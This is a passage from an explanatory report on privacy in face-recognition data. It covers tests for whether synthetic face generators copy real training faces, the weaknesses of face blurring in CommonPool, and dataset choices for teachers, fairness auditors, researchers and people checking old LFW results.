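A generator may also copy. If it draws somebody from its training data and a developer publishes the result as an invented person, that real person's face is back in circulation. To check for this, Karpukhin and colleagues look for the real training face closest to each invented one. If the invented people have embeddings s₁ to s_M and the real ones have embeddings eᵢ, their measure is

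non-leakage = average over j of minᵢ [1 − cos(sⱼ, eᵢ)].

ID-Flow scored 0.741 on a measure of how much invented faces differ from the real faces in the training data, where 0 would mean that every invented face had an exact double. The average similarity to the nearest real face was therefore about 0.26. This is reassuring, because Wu and colleagues found that pairs of different people mostly had similarities below 0.5. A cruder method, which blends the embeddings of real people, scored only 0.43 on the same measure as ID-Flow.

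An average can hide a small number of copies. Suppose 150 of the 15,000 people in SynthFaces were near-copies of real people, each with a distance of 0.1. The score would drop only from 0.741 to about 0.735, which would be easy to miss. It would be more useful to report how many invented faces a recogniser would match to a real person, and to have people look at the closest pairs.

The check also seems to cover only the faces used to train ID-Flow, not the much larger number used to train Arc2Face. To rule out copying, a developer would have to compare the final images with the training data of every generator used to make them, which may be impossible once a dataset has been withdrawn.

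### What blurring can and cannot do

Blurring faces is much cheaper than recruiting people or training a generator, but it makes the pictures useless for face recognition because it removes the features the program has to compare. Blurring the face in an LFW picture would leave the hair, clothes and background visible, and a program that still scored well above 50% on the blurred pairs would be comparing those instead of faces.

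Blurring suits tasks in which the face hardly matters, such as recognising objects or finding people in a street scene. CommonPool is a scraped collection of 12.8 billion pictures with text. Its creators trained models with and without blurred faces, and the two performed similarly on their tests. Few uses of LFW are like this, because every picture in it is cropped around a face.

CommonPool also shows how much automatic blurring can miss. Its makers chose a free face detector that, by their own measurements, found 90.5% of faces, while a commercial system from Amazon found 93.8%. In a dataset this large, missing nearly one face in ten leaves many people exposed. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* estimates that the tool missed at least 100 million pictures of real faces.

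Users can also turn the blurring off. CommonPool consists of web addresses, and each user's computer downloads the original pictures and blurs the faces unless the user changes a setting. To allow this blurring, the makers published the position of every face they detected. Anyone who wants to collect faces can use the same positions to crop them from the pictures.

People can still be identified even when their faces are well blurred. A caption may give their name, and a tattoo or birthmark may identify them to anyone who knows them. Models trained on CommonPool's blurred pictures could still guess race and gender much better than chance, either from the rest of the picture or from faces the detector missed.

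Sony used a stronger method for bystanders in FHIBE's photographs, replacing the whole person with generated background. People then checked every picture by hand. The replacement altered about 10% of the pictures and made no significant difference to results on the four tasks the researchers tried. Checking by hand was feasible for 10,318 pictures but would not be for 12.8 billion.

### A teacher

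Teachers cannot use FHIBE for the eigenfaces lesson, because the lesson trains a classifier on the pictures and Sony does not allow that. The simplest replacement is a file with pictures of only the seven politicians in the lesson.

A teacher who would rather not show real people could use synthetic faces. The lesson needs at least 70 pictures of each person, so SynthFaces, with about ten of each, would not work. IDNet, a public synthetic dataset in the 2025 review, has roughly 100 pictures per person. Seven of its people would be enough for a class, and their pictures are already small. The generator that made them was probably trained on scraped faces, which the teacher could mention.

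### A fairness auditor

FHIBE is the best starting point for checking whether a recogniser works equally well for different groups. The people in it described themselves, so an auditor does not have to rely on strangers' guesses about their race or gender. Casual Conversations can add more people, and video.

FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, but half of them have no more than nine pictures. A difference between two of these small groups could easily come from a few unusual photographs. An auditor would be safer comparing broader groups first and treating the small ones as a reason to collect more data.

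Sony's datasheet rules out using the data to test systems used by the police, though these may be the most important systems to audit. Their auditors would need another source of data, such as volunteers who had agreed to this particular use, or a government test.

### A recognition researcher

A researcher developing a new recognition method could avoid LFW by training on Vec2Face and testing on FHIBE, if the current licence allows. The researcher would lose some accuracy and could not compare the result directly with older papers, but could run a few older methods on the same data for comparison. This should usually be enough to tell whether one method is better than another.

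No consented dataset is nearly large enough for a project that needs the highest possible accuracy or a search through millions of real faces. Such a project has no good substitute for scraped faces yet, so the researcher has to justify using them for that particular project, and the fact that others use them is a poor reason.

### Someone reproducing an old result

Checking a published LFW score requires LFW itself. The score depends on 6,000 specific pairs of photos, including the ones with wrong names, so a similar set of photos of consenting people would give a different number.

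The best reason to keep some access to LFW is to check old results. An archive could hold one copy, run researchers' programs on the pairs of photos and return the scores. Researchers would never handle the photos, and the archive could store them under numbers instead of names. Many old results could be checked this way, though a researcher studying a particular mistake would have to see the faces involved.

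Although anyone can download LFW from Kaggle, this would let a conference or a university tell its researchers to stop keeping their own copies without making old results impossible to check.

Judging by Wu and colleagues' figures, only about 4,270 people appear in the main test. Deleting the other nearly 1,500 people from the archive would not change the scores of any method that did not train on them.
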